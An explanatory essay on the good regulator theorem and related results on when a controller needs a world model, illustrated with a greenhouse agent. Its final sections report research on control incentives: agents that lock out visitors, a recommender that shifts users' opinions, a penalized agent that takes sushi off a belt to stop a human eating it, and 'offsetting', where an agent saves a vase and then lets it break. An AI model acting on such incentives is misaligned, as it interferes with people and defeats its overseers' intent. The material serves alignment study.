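Conant and Ashby knew that "model" has no agreed meaning. They began with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which is plainly a model, then considered maps with exaggerated heights and a subway map that preserves only the connections. They found no natural boundary between what counts as a model and what doesn't. They also acknowledged that one could seemingly make a claim like their title true by adjusting the definitions.

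Conant and Ashby prove that a function from states to actions exists, although their abstract uses the stronger word "isomorphic". An isomorphism normally works in both directions, so one could also infer the state from the action. This is possible with the cowl but not with the valve, which stays shut at every pressure.

Thobani's counterexample is a golfer on ground sloped so that every putt ends up in the hole. The golfer can hold the putter at 63 degrees every time. The angle is a function of the hole's location, because a constant is a function of any variable, but it doesn't model the location in any interesting sense. Thobani thinks a genuine model has to make predictions about the system that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

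Harwood's generous reading is that Conant and Ashby may have meant only that looking at R gives information about S, which is sometimes true, as it is for the cowl. Acting as a function of the state might then be necessary but not sufficient for modelling in the ordinary sense. But Harwood prefers to treat the theorem as a neat result about entropy that has little to do with models. When one reader asked whether this was really the whole theorem, since it seemed too obvious to be interesting, Harwood agreed that it was not very interesting.

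### Predictable outcomes and good ones

A low-entropy outcome is predictable but can still be bad, as when a greenhouse is stuck at 40 °C. In some systems, aiming for low entropy can even favour the bad outcome. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of streets that tend to fill up with garbage. A regulator that tries to clear the garbage succeeds only some of the time, which makes the state of the streets less predictable. A regulator that does nothing counts as "good" because it leaves the streets predictably filthy.

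Another commenter replied that a good regulator here means one that keeps the output *regular*, and that Conant and Ashby never equated low entropy with high utility. This is a fair defence of their definition, but it means the theorem also covers regulators that nobody would want.

Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was keeping the outcome within a narrow range, and that where the range lay was a matter of choice. This is true of the cowl, because the agent can switch from one direction to another just by changing c, but not of the valve, because zero is the only flow the agent can keep perfectly steady.

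Wentworth's own defence is that a designer can define the outcome so that worse results come with more randomness. Suppose Z is a written record, and every cold night adds a string of coin tosses to it. A regulator that minimizes the record's entropy then has a reason to prevent cold nights. Another commenter found that this needs a correction term, because the record's entropy also includes the uncertainty about which nights are cold. With the correction, minimizing entropy is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. But the coin tosses make the outcome partly random even for a given action and state, which the 1970 proof doesn't allow.

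Conversely, a regulator can meet its goal without minimizing entropy. On a night when the unheated greenhouse would end at 15 °C, heater settings of +3, +6 and +9 lead to 18, 21 and 24 °C, all within the grower's range. An agent that picks one of the three at random never fails on such nights. But its actions lead to different outcomes in the same state, which breaks the lemma's rule for optimal regulators, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For a maintenance goal with a reasonably wide target set, the theorem therefore doesn't even establish that the agent's actions must be a function of the state.

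### Acting on errors and acting on causes

Conant and Ashby distinguish two kinds of regulation by their source of information: *error-controlled* regulation acts after the regulated variable has started to move, while *cause-controlled* regulation senses the disturbance itself. This distinction may matter more for maintenance goals than the theorem does.

A cow uses both to keep its blood at a steady temperature. A centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, a sensitive thermometer in its brain registers a rise in temperature with no fall beforehand, because the skin has sensed the cold air and the body has begun to respond before any error occurs. The error-controlled reflex ordinarily acts only as a reserve.

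Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it can never reduce H(Z) to zero. The regulator detects the disturbance only through its effect on the variable, so if the variable never moved, the regulator would receive no signal. Cause control can, in principle, regulate perfectly.

Richard Kennaway, commenting on Harwood's post, objects that the theorem doesn't cover a room thermostat, because a thermostat senses the outcome Z and not S. Harwood replies that time can be divided into steps, so that the room's temperature affects the controller and the controller affects the temperature at the next step. Kennaway rejects this because the thermostat and the room form a continuous loop of cause and effect.

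Even if Harwood is right, the theorem establishes very little about thermostats. If the present temperature counts as part of S, the theorem shows that the heater's setting depends on the room's temperature. Wentworth calls the theorem's content trivial for this kind of feedback control. *From Maps to Metabolism* can therefore describe a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense", but that doesn't mean the thermostat has a model of the weather.

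Kennaway also points out that the controller of a purely cause-controlled heater would need data on the outdoor temperature, the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater, the temperature of adjoining rooms and the heat from any people or pets. A thermostat needs only the room temperature, which reflects the combined effect of all these factors. Another commenter gives the example of a robot that estimates its position from the turning of its wheels. Kennaway replies that such a robot controls its estimated position, which can drift away from its real one. Cause control is perfect only if the regulator senses every disturbance that matters and predicts the effect of each exactly, so a greenhouse agent, like the cow, is better off with both cause control and error control.

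Like a reactive maintenance goal, error control needs a safety margin, whose size depends on how fast the variable can move. Suppose the heater takes half an hour to have any effect. An agent that holds the air at 24 °C has 6 °C to spare, so it can wait until the reading on its indoor thermometer starts to fall, if the air cools by less than 12 °C an hour. If a storm could cool the greenhouse faster than that, the agent needs to know about the storm before the indoor temperature changes. An outdoor thermometer might give it a few minutes' warning, a weather station twenty kilometres upwind half an hour, and a forecast a day. Sensing closer to the origin of the disturbance gives the agent more time to respond. But a forecast gives no warning of a visitor who leaves the door open, so the agent would have to add sources of information rather than just replace one with another.

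The agent has a reason to keep adding them under Conant and Ashby's standard of success as long as they reduce the variation in temperature at all, but under the grower's standard it can stop once it has enough warning to keep the temperature within the target set.

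## When a regulator does need a model

Conant and Ashby's proof counts any function from states to actions as a model, so even a valve that stays shut qualifies. Later authors made stronger assumptions or required a richer kind of model, and some of them showed that a regulator must carry information about its surroundings. Their results are easy to confuse because "model" means something different in nearly every one. Machine learning has the same problem with the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can count as implicitly containing a model of the world.

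### A copy of the disturbance's dynamics

Control engineers have a more precise relative of the good regulator theorem, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. According to Ruffini's summary in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them.

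Suppose the greenhouse leaks heat at a constant 2 °C per hour and the target is 21 °C. A proportional controller adds heat in proportion to the error, here 4 °C per hour for each degree below the target. The temperature settles when the heating balances the leak, so 4 × error = 2, and the greenhouse stays at 20.5 °C. The controller can't remove this 0.5 °C offset, because with no error it would supply no heat.

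Integral action removes it. The controller keeps a running total of past errors and also adds heat in proportion to that total. While the greenhouse is below 21 °C, the total and the heating both grow. The total stops growing only when the error is zero, and by then the heat added in proportion to it is exactly 2 °C per hour by itself. The running total is a copy of the leak in the sense of the principle, since both stay constant when nothing acts on them.

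A designer could instead make the heater add a fixed 2 °C per hour. This also removes the offset, but if a cracked pane raises the leak to 3 °C per hour, an offset of 0.25 °C appears. The running total adjusts to any constant leak without anyone measuring it, and it still works if the heater is a little weaker than its rating. Engineers call this *robust* regulation.

For a constant leak, the controller needs only a very simple copy. If the leak instead rises and falls over each day by 2 °C per hour either side of its average, the temperature still swings by about 0.13 °C either way, even when the controller adds 4 °C per hour for each degree-hour in its running total. To remove the swing completely, the controller needs a part that oscillates by itself every 24 hours, which is a crude model of day and night.

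The grower, however, accepts any temperature from 18 to 24 °C, not just the 21 °C target, and the proportional controller alone can keep the temperature in that range with any constant leak up to 12 °C per hour. The principle therefore doesn't require an agent with this goal to have an internal model. Ruffini adds that the classical theorem covers only linear systems whose properties don't change over time, and that nonlinear systems have no complete equivalent without further structural assumptions. A limit on the heater's power is enough to make the system nonlinear.

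### Storing information for a later decision

A controller with a running total stores the effect of past errors, not an estimate of tonight's weather. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth asks when a regulator has to store such an estimate. In his version, the regulator receives information X and stores a summary of it, M, which is its model. It then receives further information Y and chooses its action using only M and Y. Under four conditions, M must be equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each state of the system given X.

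1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, in the sense of maximizing expected utility.
2. Information arrives at different times, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
3. Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. Later information can pose many different problems. Whenever two early observations imply different probabilities, some later observation makes the best action differ between them.

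The fourth condition matters most. Suppose the day's weather readings imply a probability p of frost, frost in an unheated greenhouse costs the grower £100, and heating all night costs £20. Heating is worthwhile if p is above 0.2, so the agent can reduce the whole day's readings to one bit. Now suppose the electricity company announces the price of heating only at dusk, and it can be anything from £0 to £100. If one day's readings imply a probability of 0.30 and another's imply 0.31, heating at £30.50 is worthwhile on the second day but not on the first. For any two different probabilities, some price makes heating worthwhile at one but not the other, so the agent has to store p itself.

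Wentworth's proof applies the same reasoning to the general case. If two sets of readings imply the same probabilities, the best plan is the same at every price, so storing anything that distinguishes them would waste memory. If they imply different probabilities, the best actions differ at some price, so the agent must store something different for each. The summary therefore records the probabilities and nothing else about the readings, in whatever encoding the designer chooses.

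The agent in this example had the same goal every night, but a one-bit summary wasn't enough because the price changed. A single upkeep goal can therefore meet the fourth condition. This agent's goal wouldn't meet it if heating were free, because the agent would then heat every night and could forget the readings. The third condition also matters, because an agent that keeps a complete log of its sensors can consult that log at dusk, and the theorem doesn't require it to have worked out any probabilities beforehand.

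The proof in Wentworth's post covers only regulators that decide perfectly and store as little information as possible, and trained neural networks do neither. It therefore doesn't establish one commenter's conclusion that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models, though that may well be true.

### Information about the disturbance

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a bound that applies to good and bad regulators alike. Let X be the initial state of the environment, A the regulator's action, Y the final state, and ΔH = H(X) − H(Y) the amount of entropy removed. Then

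ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind policy) + I(X;A).

A blind policy chooses its action without any information about X, for example by always doing the same thing or tossing a coin. The first term on the right is the most entropy that any blind policy could remove, starting from any distribution of X. If a regulator removes more than that, the mutual information between the state and its action must be at least as large as the excess, and "model" here means only this mutual information.

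A guessing game illustrates the bound. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player who sees some, all or none of its digits enters a string too. The computer outputs 00000 if the two strings match and its own string otherwise. The player tries to minimize the output's entropy. A player who sees none of the digits can do no better than to enter a fixed string such as 11111, which leaves 4.94 of the original 5 bits. A player who sees the first digit can match two of the 32 strings, which leaves 4.85 bits. Seeing two digits lets the player match four strings, which leaves 4.64 bits, and seeing all five lets the player match every string, which leaves 0 bits.

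A player who sees four digits still matches only half the strings and leaves 2.83 bits of entropy, so the fifth digit removes more entropy than the other four together. The theorem limits the total reduction, not the reduction from each further bit. Information also doesn't guarantee a reduction. If a player sees the whole string and enters the opposite of every digit, the action has 5 bits of mutual information with the string but removes no entropy.

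When applied to Ashby's tables, the bound gives the law of requisite variety with buffers. If up to k disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response, the best blind policy can remove log₂ k bits, which is the amount a buffer subtracts in Ashby's law.

The blind term can also be large for the wrong reason. A 2026 extension of the theorem deals with this by measuring success against a goal distribution, which specifies how often each outcome should occur. In one of its examples, an agent restores a service with six fault modes by choosing among five actions. For simplicity, suppose all six faults are equally common, one action repairs two of them, and each of the other four repairs one. An agent that always restores the service removes all log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of uncertainty.

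But a blind agent can also make the outcome certain by always failing. If the fault is one of the five that a particular action doesn't repair, taking that action every time leaves the service down every time, which removes up to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty. The original theorem therefore shows only that the successful agent has at least 2.58 − 2.32 = 0.26 bits of information about the fault.

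The extension uses a fairer baseline, an agent that tries to restore the service without knowing the fault. On the extension's measure, its best policy is to choose the action that repairs two faults a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Its chance of success is then ⅓ for two of the faults and ⅙ for the other four. The average of −log₂ of these chances is 2.25 bits, and any agent that always succeeds must have at least that much information about the fault. (For agents that sometimes fail, the bound includes a correction term.)

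This is a much better result for maintenance, because it ties the information to keeping the service running rather than to making the outcome predictable. It still doesn't show that the agent represents the faults in any way it could reason with, since warning lights wired directly to the repairs would have the same 2.25 bits.

Ruffini's own theorem replaces entropy with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given record. Let Δ be the number of bits by which switching on the regulator reduces the complexity of the outcome record. Let M be the number of bits saved by describing the world and the regulator together instead of separately. Given the record, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most C × 2^M × 2^(−Δ), where C is a constant. A large Δ therefore makes it unlikely that the world and the regulator share little information.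 The bound assumes that shorter programs are more probable in advance, and no algorithm can compute the exact complexity of every record. It also allows exceptions, such as a shut valve, which turns an irregular flow of water into a string of zeros but shares almost no information with the mains.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that covers every good regulator, but the models it describes depend partly on an observer's interpretation. They use the strict definition of regulation, in which the agent and its environment never leave some subset of the target set of joint states. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur with it in that subset and treat the list as the agent's belief about which state its environment is in.

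A greenhouse thermostat turns the heater on at 19 °C or below and off at 23 °C or above. In each time step, the greenhouse warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. Once this cycle is running, the temperature is between 19 and 22 °C at the start of a step with the heater on, and between 20 and 23 °C at the start of a step with it off. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19 to 22 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is 20 to 23 °C.

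This interpretation is valid only if the beliefs update consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new list must include every state that someone with the old list could not rule out. It may include more, because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget what it no longer needs. The thermostat, for example, reads the exact temperature but keeps only "on" or "off". Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute consistent beliefs to it under which its goal always remains satisfied.

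The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so it has one unchanging belief, that the environment is in a state from which the door will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and witness. They conclude that their theorem doesn't support Conant and Ashby's advice to design regulators by building a model first. The proof is for deterministic systems in discrete time, and they say it is not obvious how to extend it to random ones.

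A greenhouse agent that succeeds therefore has a model in this sense, but so do water barrels that keep the greenhouse in range without an agent. It is more informative to ask how much the attributed beliefs change with the agent's internal state. In a well-insulated greenhouse in a mild climate, they might hardly change at all.

### Competence across shifts and goals

Another approach is to work out what an agent must know to do well on many tasks. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider agents that must adapt to distributional shifts, which are changes in the process that generates the agent's data. In the greenhouse, a new heater or a change of crop might cause one. Regret is the gap between an agent's performance and the best possible performance. Richens and Everitt prove that any agent whose regret stays within a bound over a large enough set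 of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, and that for an optimal agent the model is exact.

A causal model specifies what would happen if someone changed a variable, as well as which variables occur together. Wet glass often accompanies cold air in a greenhouse, but wiping the glass won't warm the air. Researchers already knew that a causal model is enough to find good policies after a shift, and Richens and Everitt prove the converse. Whether an upkeep task meets their condition depends on how much changes around it. A greenhouse agent that works for one season with the same equipment may face too few shifts for the theorem to apply.

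*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. Its world model is a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance that each action in each state leads to each next state. A goal is either a sequence of steps, each required now, next or eventually, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate.

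They then recover the transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and observing its first action. Suppose we want to know the probability that a clear evening with the vents open ends in frost. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives. In one, it must start by switching on a lamp, and frost must then follow at most 30 of the next 100 such evenings. In the other, it must start by ringing a bell, and frost must follow more than 30. Its first action shows which alternative it treats as more likely. We then repeat this with other thresholds. If the agent changes from the bell to the lamp at a threshold of about 40, the probability of frost is about 0.4.

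Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate, for a transition whose true probability is P, is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is ½ and the agent handles goals of depth 101 with a 50% failure rate, the error is at most 0.1. At depth 10,001, it is at most 0.01. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 1 in 1,000, the maximum error at depth 101 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. An agent could meet the condition and still know almost nothing about a rare storm that could end its task.

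To test the procedure, they built a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more competent agents. They repeated the experiment ten times. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging evidence that the result survives some violation of its assumptions, but the test environment was very small.

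The result depends on the depth of the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step need not reveal any bound on any transition probability. They conclude that such *myopic* agents don't have to learn a world model. A proportional controller is similar, since it responds only to the present error.

The theorem requires that the agent fully observe its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops this requirement and also allows the agent to choose its actions at random. The guarantee becomes weaker, with the maximum error rising from about 0.05 to 0.08 for goals of depth 201, a failure rate of 10% and a true probability of ½. Cifuentes also shows that an agent without randomness need only be competent at goals with two alternative sequences,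 a far smaller set than the original theorem assumes.

Cifuentes discusses a strange consequence of the extension. An optimal agent must contain the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. It can achieve a goal without being able to observe that it has, because the goals refer to the real states, not its observations. If we state the goals in terms of observations, the result no longer holds, and an agent that always observes the same thing can be optimal without containing any information about the world. Similarly, in the greenhouse, an agent whose goal is to keep the *reading* between 18 and 24 °C may need less information than one whose goal is to keep the *air* in that range.

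Three features of these theorems make them hard to apply to a single maintenance goal. They apply only to agents that accept many different goals, whereas a thermostat has one. The goals can use "now", "next" and "eventually" but not "always", which is the natural way to write a maintenance goal. Even the maintenance robot that Richens and colleagues use as an example has an achievement goal, which is to fix one broken machine or alert an engineer. Both papers also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other state, which rules out permanent failure.

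A greenhouse agent built on a language model might still satisfy conditions like these, because it can pursue many goals besides upkeep. But its world model would then be a result of its general competence and would exist before the grower gave it the greenhouse. The theorem proves only that anyone who can question the agent in this way can recover the probabilities from its choices, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

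### A single reward

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) is about an agent closer to one with a single upkeep goal. The agent maximizes one reward, which can be any function of the state that isn't the same everywhere. The greenhouse agent, for example, might receive 0.9 when the temperature is in range and 0.1 when it isn't. If the environment has n states and m actions, an observer who initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely learns exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment from seeing the agent's optimal policy.

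The proof relies on counting policies. A policy assigns one of m actions to each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies. If we swap the effects of two actions in some state, the best policy swaps those actions in that state too. By this symmetry, each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Exact ties between policies have probability zero, so that share is 1/mⁿ. Seeing the optimal policy therefore gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

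For a greenhouse with twelve states and four heater settings, this comes to 24 bits. A complete description takes 12 × 4 × 11 = 528 independent probabilities, so 24 bits is a very partial model. The observer learns which setting is best in each state but can't determine any single probability from that, which is why the result is compatible with the theorem about myopic agents. If +9 is the best setting on a freezing night, its chance of success could be 90% or 9%, provided the other settings do worse.

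Harwood and colleagues get the same number of bits whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed number of steps, a discounted total over infinitely many steps, or its long-run average. By this measure, an agent that keeps the greenhouse warm indefinitely therefore has no more information in its policy than one that keeps it warm for two weeks. The number is also the same for a reward unrelated to maintenance. Among the results so far, this is the most direct evidence that maintenance creates no special need for a model.

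The exact figure depends on what the observer already knows. Most people know that heaters warm the air, so they would learn less than 24 bits from seeing the agent turn one on. A wide target set also brings back the ties. On a 15 °C night, for instance, any of three heater settings keeps the temperature within the target set. Such ties have probability zero in an environment chosen at random from all possible ones, but they are common in a greenhouse with a predictable heater and a wide target set. When several policies are optimal, the agent needs less information to find one.

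The agent also need not have learned the information itself. A manufacturer who understands the local climate can set a timer correctly, and the timer's settings will carry information about the climate. The proof covers optimal policies that use no randomness or memory, in environments the agent observes fully. Harwood and colleagues leave good but suboptimal policies for future work.

### What creates the need for a model

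If every night were the same, one fixed heater setting would keep a greenhouse warm for one night or for forty years, and none of these theorems would require the agent running it to track anything. If the nights vary, the agent needs information about them unless a buffer absorbs the difference. If the heater is slow, the agent needs that information earlier. If the agent can't store all its readings, it may have to summarize them as probabilities, provided that later events can change the best action. If it has to handle many goals or changed conditions, it may need a model of how its actions affect the world.

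An agent may face all of these pressures whether it has a maintenance goal or a one-time goal, such as warming the greenhouse by Friday. The table gives the conditions under which each result applies.

| Result | Main conditions | What "model" means | Agent with one upkeep goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model principle | Linear system; perfect and robust regulation | A copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance | Not required if the target set allows small errors |
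| Wentworth's repaired theorem | Optimal decisions; early information; costly storage; many possible later problems | A stored probability for each state of the system | Required only if later events vary enough and memory is scarce |
| Touchette–Lloyd theorem and its 2026 extension | The regulator does better than any blind policy | Mutual information between state and action | Required to the extent that buffers and fixed responses are not enough |
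| Ruffini's theorem | Simpler programs are more probable; the regulator makes the record simpler | Shared information between the programs for world and regulator | Probable if regulation simplifies the record a great deal, but not certain |
| Virgo and colleagues | Deterministic system that never leaves the target set | Beliefs that an observer attributes | Always possible to attribute, but may be trivial |
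| Richens and Everitt | Low regret across many distributional shifts | An approximate causal model | Required only if the task involves many such shifts |
| Richens and colleagues; Cifuentes | Competence at many goals with several steps; no permanent failure | Transition probabilities that an observer can recover | Does not follow from one goal |
| Harwood and colleagues | Optimal policy for one reward; observer with no prior knowledge of the actions' effects | n log₂ m bits about the environment | A partial model, the same size for any horizon |

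## From modelling the environment to controlling it

Neither the law of requisite variety nor the good regulator theorem covers control of the source of disturbances. In Ashby's game, the disturbance D picks a row, the regulator R responds with a column, and R's choice doesn't affect which rows D can pick next. Even cause-controlled regulation only compensates for the causes it senses, as when a cow's skin detects an icy wind and the cow makes more heat.

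The conclusion that a greenhouse agent will try to control its surroundings depends on three further premises, any of which can be false. First, the agent must fall short of its goal with its present means, or at least use more resources than necessary to meet it. Second, some action available to the agent must affect the source of a disturbance. Third, that action must serve the goal better than the alternatives, after accounting for whatever drawbacks the agent considers.

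### Five ways to close a shortfall

Suppose a new grower raises orchids and accepts only one dawn temperature, 21 °C. The greenhouse still has twelve kinds of night and a heater with four settings, so the agent can't reduce the number of possible dawn temperatures below three. Suppose also that each kind of night combines one of four kinds of weather with one of three ways evening visitors may leave the door. With the door shut and the heater off, the dawn temperature would be 12, 15, 18 or 21 °C, depending on the weather. Leaving the door ajar lowers it by 1 °C and leaving it wide open lowers it by 2 °C, so the unheated dawn temperatures are the whole numbers of degrees from 10 to 21.

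A heater that adds any whole number of degrees from 0 to 11 would give the agent eight more responses. The agent would also need more information, because twelve responses are useful only if it can tell all twelve kinds of night apart. The extra 1.58 bits are about the door, so the agent would need to monitor what visitors do with it.

It could add a buffer instead. A curtain of plastic strips inside the doorway would keep the warm air in whether the door was open or closed. Nights with the same weather would then end at the same temperature, and the four existing settings would bring every night to 21 °C.

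Locking the door before the visitors arrive would have the same effect on the temperature. It would remove eight of the twelve disturbances at their source and leave only the four kinds of weather.

The grower could also widen the target to include 19 and 20 °C, which the agent can already achieve. This is the grower's decision, because an agent that relaxed the target by itself would be giving up its goal.

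Finally, the orchids could move to a smaller greenhouse behind the grower's house, where the weather is the same but nobody visits. The bacterium with only two actions also copes with a complicated environment by moving. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, its blind movements are normally enough to bring it to a favourable place, so it escapes dangers it could never counteract.

| Way to close the gap | Fewest possible outcomes | Resources needed | Effect on other people | Effect on the agent's reach |
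|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain eight responses | 12/12 = 1 | New heater and door sensor | The agent monitors visitors | Grows |
| Add a buffer | 12/(3 × 4) = 1 | Curtain | Slight inconvenience | None |
| Remove disturbances at source | 4/4 = 1 | Lock | Visitors can't enter in the evening | Grows to include the door |
| Widen the target | 12/4 = 3, all now acceptable | None | The grower accepts less precision | None |
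| Move to calmer surroundings | 4/4 = 1 | Second greenhouse | Little | Shrinks, with room for fewer orchids |

The law of requisite variety gives no reason to prefer one of these to another. The choice depends on what they cost, what the agent is allowed to do and which actions are available to it. Suppose the heater and sensor cost £300, the curtain £40 and the lock £10. An agent that compares only prices will choose the lock, because its price leaves out the cost to visitors, which is most of the total. If the grower expects fifty evening visitors a year and counts £1 for each one turned away, the lock costs £60 in the first year and the curtain is the better choice. If the agent can't operate a lock or hire anyone to fit one, the lock isn't an option.

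Discussions of the law can easily overlook control of the source. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* restates Ashby's entropy bound with a term K for buffering, in a form it attributes to Aulin:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

The article lists three ways to lower the variety of the outcomes: more buffering, more variety of action, and more knowledge of which action to choose. Reducing the variety of the disturbances, H(D), is a fourth, since H(D) is also on the right-hand side. If the twelve kinds of night are equally common, locking the door reduces H(D) from 3.58 bits to 2. The article omits this because it treats the disturbances as given. That is reasonable for weather, but a locked door can keep visitors out.

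For the tomato grower who accepts anything from 18 to 24 °C, two heater settings already give the agent enough variety. The agent might still lock the door to save fuel, but requisite variety gives it no reason to.

### A formal test for control incentives

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a test for whether a goal creates a reason to control a particular variable. They represent a decision problem as a *causal influence diagram*, with one node for the agent's decision, one for its utility (how well it meets its goal) and one for each other variable. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

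A variable has *value of control* if the agent could do better by being allowed to set it. A diagram permits this if and only if a path of arrows leads from the variable to the utility, after we delete the arrows from observations that can't help the agent. But the agent may have no way to influence such a variable, so Everitt and colleagues also define an *instrumental control incentive*, which takes account of what the agent can influence. A diagram permits one if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the utility.

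In Ashby's fixed setting, the disturbance and the regulator's decision both have arrows to the outcome, which has an arrow to the utility. An arrow also runs from the disturbance to the decision, because the regulator sees the disturbance before acting. The disturbance has value of control, since a regulator that could choose it would benefit from doing so. But there can be no control incentive on the disturbance, because no arrow runs to it from the decision.

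The disturbance can, however, have what Everitt and colleagues call a *response incentive*, meaning every optimal policy reacts to it. In Ashby's table, the agent can have a reason to model the weather but has no reason to try to control it.

With the lock added, the agent chooses at dusk whether to lock the door as well as how to set the heater, so an arrow runs from the decision to the door's position. Other arrows run from the door's position to the dawn temperature and from the temperature to the utility, so the diagram now permits a control incentive for the door.

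Whether the agent has that incentive depends on the numbers. To check, we take an optimal policy and ask what would happen if the door behaved as it would have under a different decision, while the policy's other effects stayed the same. The agent has the incentive if this changes the expected utility under every optimal policy. The orchid grower's agent does best by locking the door and choosing the heater setting for the weather, which gives 21 °C every night. Suppose an unlocked door ends up shut, ajar or wide open equally often. With the same heater settings but an unlocked door, the temperature would reach 21 °C on only a third of nights, so the agent has an incentive to control the door.

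The tomato grower's agent has the same diagram but no such incentive. It can keep the temperature in range every night, whatever the visitors do, by choosing between two heater settings based on the weather alone. The door makes no difference to this policy's success, and the policy is optimal if locking the door costs nothing and saves nothing. For the orchid grower's agent, the strip curtain would remove the incentive by deleting the arrow from the door to the temperature. Buffers and wide targets can therefore remove a reason to control people as well as lower the demands on the regulator.

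The added arrow can't run from a decision to a disturbance that the agent has already observed, because these diagrams have no loops. In Ashby's game, R moves after D, so an arrow from R could only lead to D's *next* move. Influencing that move is useful only if the next round also counts towards the goal, as it does when the goal is to keep something going.

An agent's need for information can give it a reason to control things. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a forerunner of the 2021 paper, distinguishes controlling a variable for its direct effects from controlling it to get information. In its fitness-tracking example, the agent has an incentive to intervene on physical activity for direct control and on the tracker's firmware for information. Similarly, a greenhouse agent might want to stop visitors hanging their coats over the thermometer, although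 the coats don't cool the air. Its need for a good model then gives it a reason to control people, but only if it lacks an easier way to get the same information, such as a second thermometer.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing unwanted incentives by changing what the agent is rewarded for. A system that recommends posts to maximize clicks has an incentive to influence users' opinions, because more emotional users may be easier to predict. If the system is instead rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* opinions, changing those opinions no longer increases its reward.

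Their criterion has several limits. It can't compare the strengths of two incentives, it requires knowing the causal structure, and it covers only a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. It also leaves out side effects. For example, fumes from the heater could kill a neighbour's hedge even though the agent has no incentive to control the hedge.

### The sushi experiments

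Work on preventing such side effects produced an early demonstration of how preserving things can lead to interference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents whose reward includes a penalty for changing the world. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline,

where β sets the weight of the penalty. A designer might use the state of the world at the start as the baseline. The agent then has something close to a maintenance goal for its whole environment, in addition to its task.

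To test this, they built a small grid world with a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt. The belt moves one square each time the agent acts, and if the dish reaches the end, a hungry human eats it. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, regardless of what happens to the sushi, and it can get there just as quickly whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt.

They compared several ways to measure deviation. *Relative reachability* is the average amount by which states have become harder to reach than they were from the baseline. Once the human has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish, so the penalty rises. *Attainable utility* similarly compares the rewards the agent could earn under various other goals. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. Agents scored 1 for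 leaving the sushi alone and 0 for interfering.

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent scored 0 under both measures because it took the sushi off the belt to keep the human from eating it. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8. The penalty made the agent worse, even though the experimenters used the best-performing of eight β values between 0.1 and 300. But the two routes were equally long, so interfering did not lengthen the agent's route. The experiment shows that the agent preferred to interfere, but not how much it would have given up to do so.

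A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the exact starting state, didn't cause interference. The moving belt made a return impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and gave the agent no reason to act. A goal of preserving something gives an agent no incentive to control its environment once the goal is certain to fail.

The sushi problem went away when the baseline became the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The human would have eaten the dish anyway, so the agent no longer received a penalty for allowing it. But this baseline caused another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. When they rewarded an agent for saving a vase from breaking at the end of a conveyor belt, some versions of the penalty led it to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.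 A greenhouse agent with such a penalty might save seedlings from a frost and then let them freeze.

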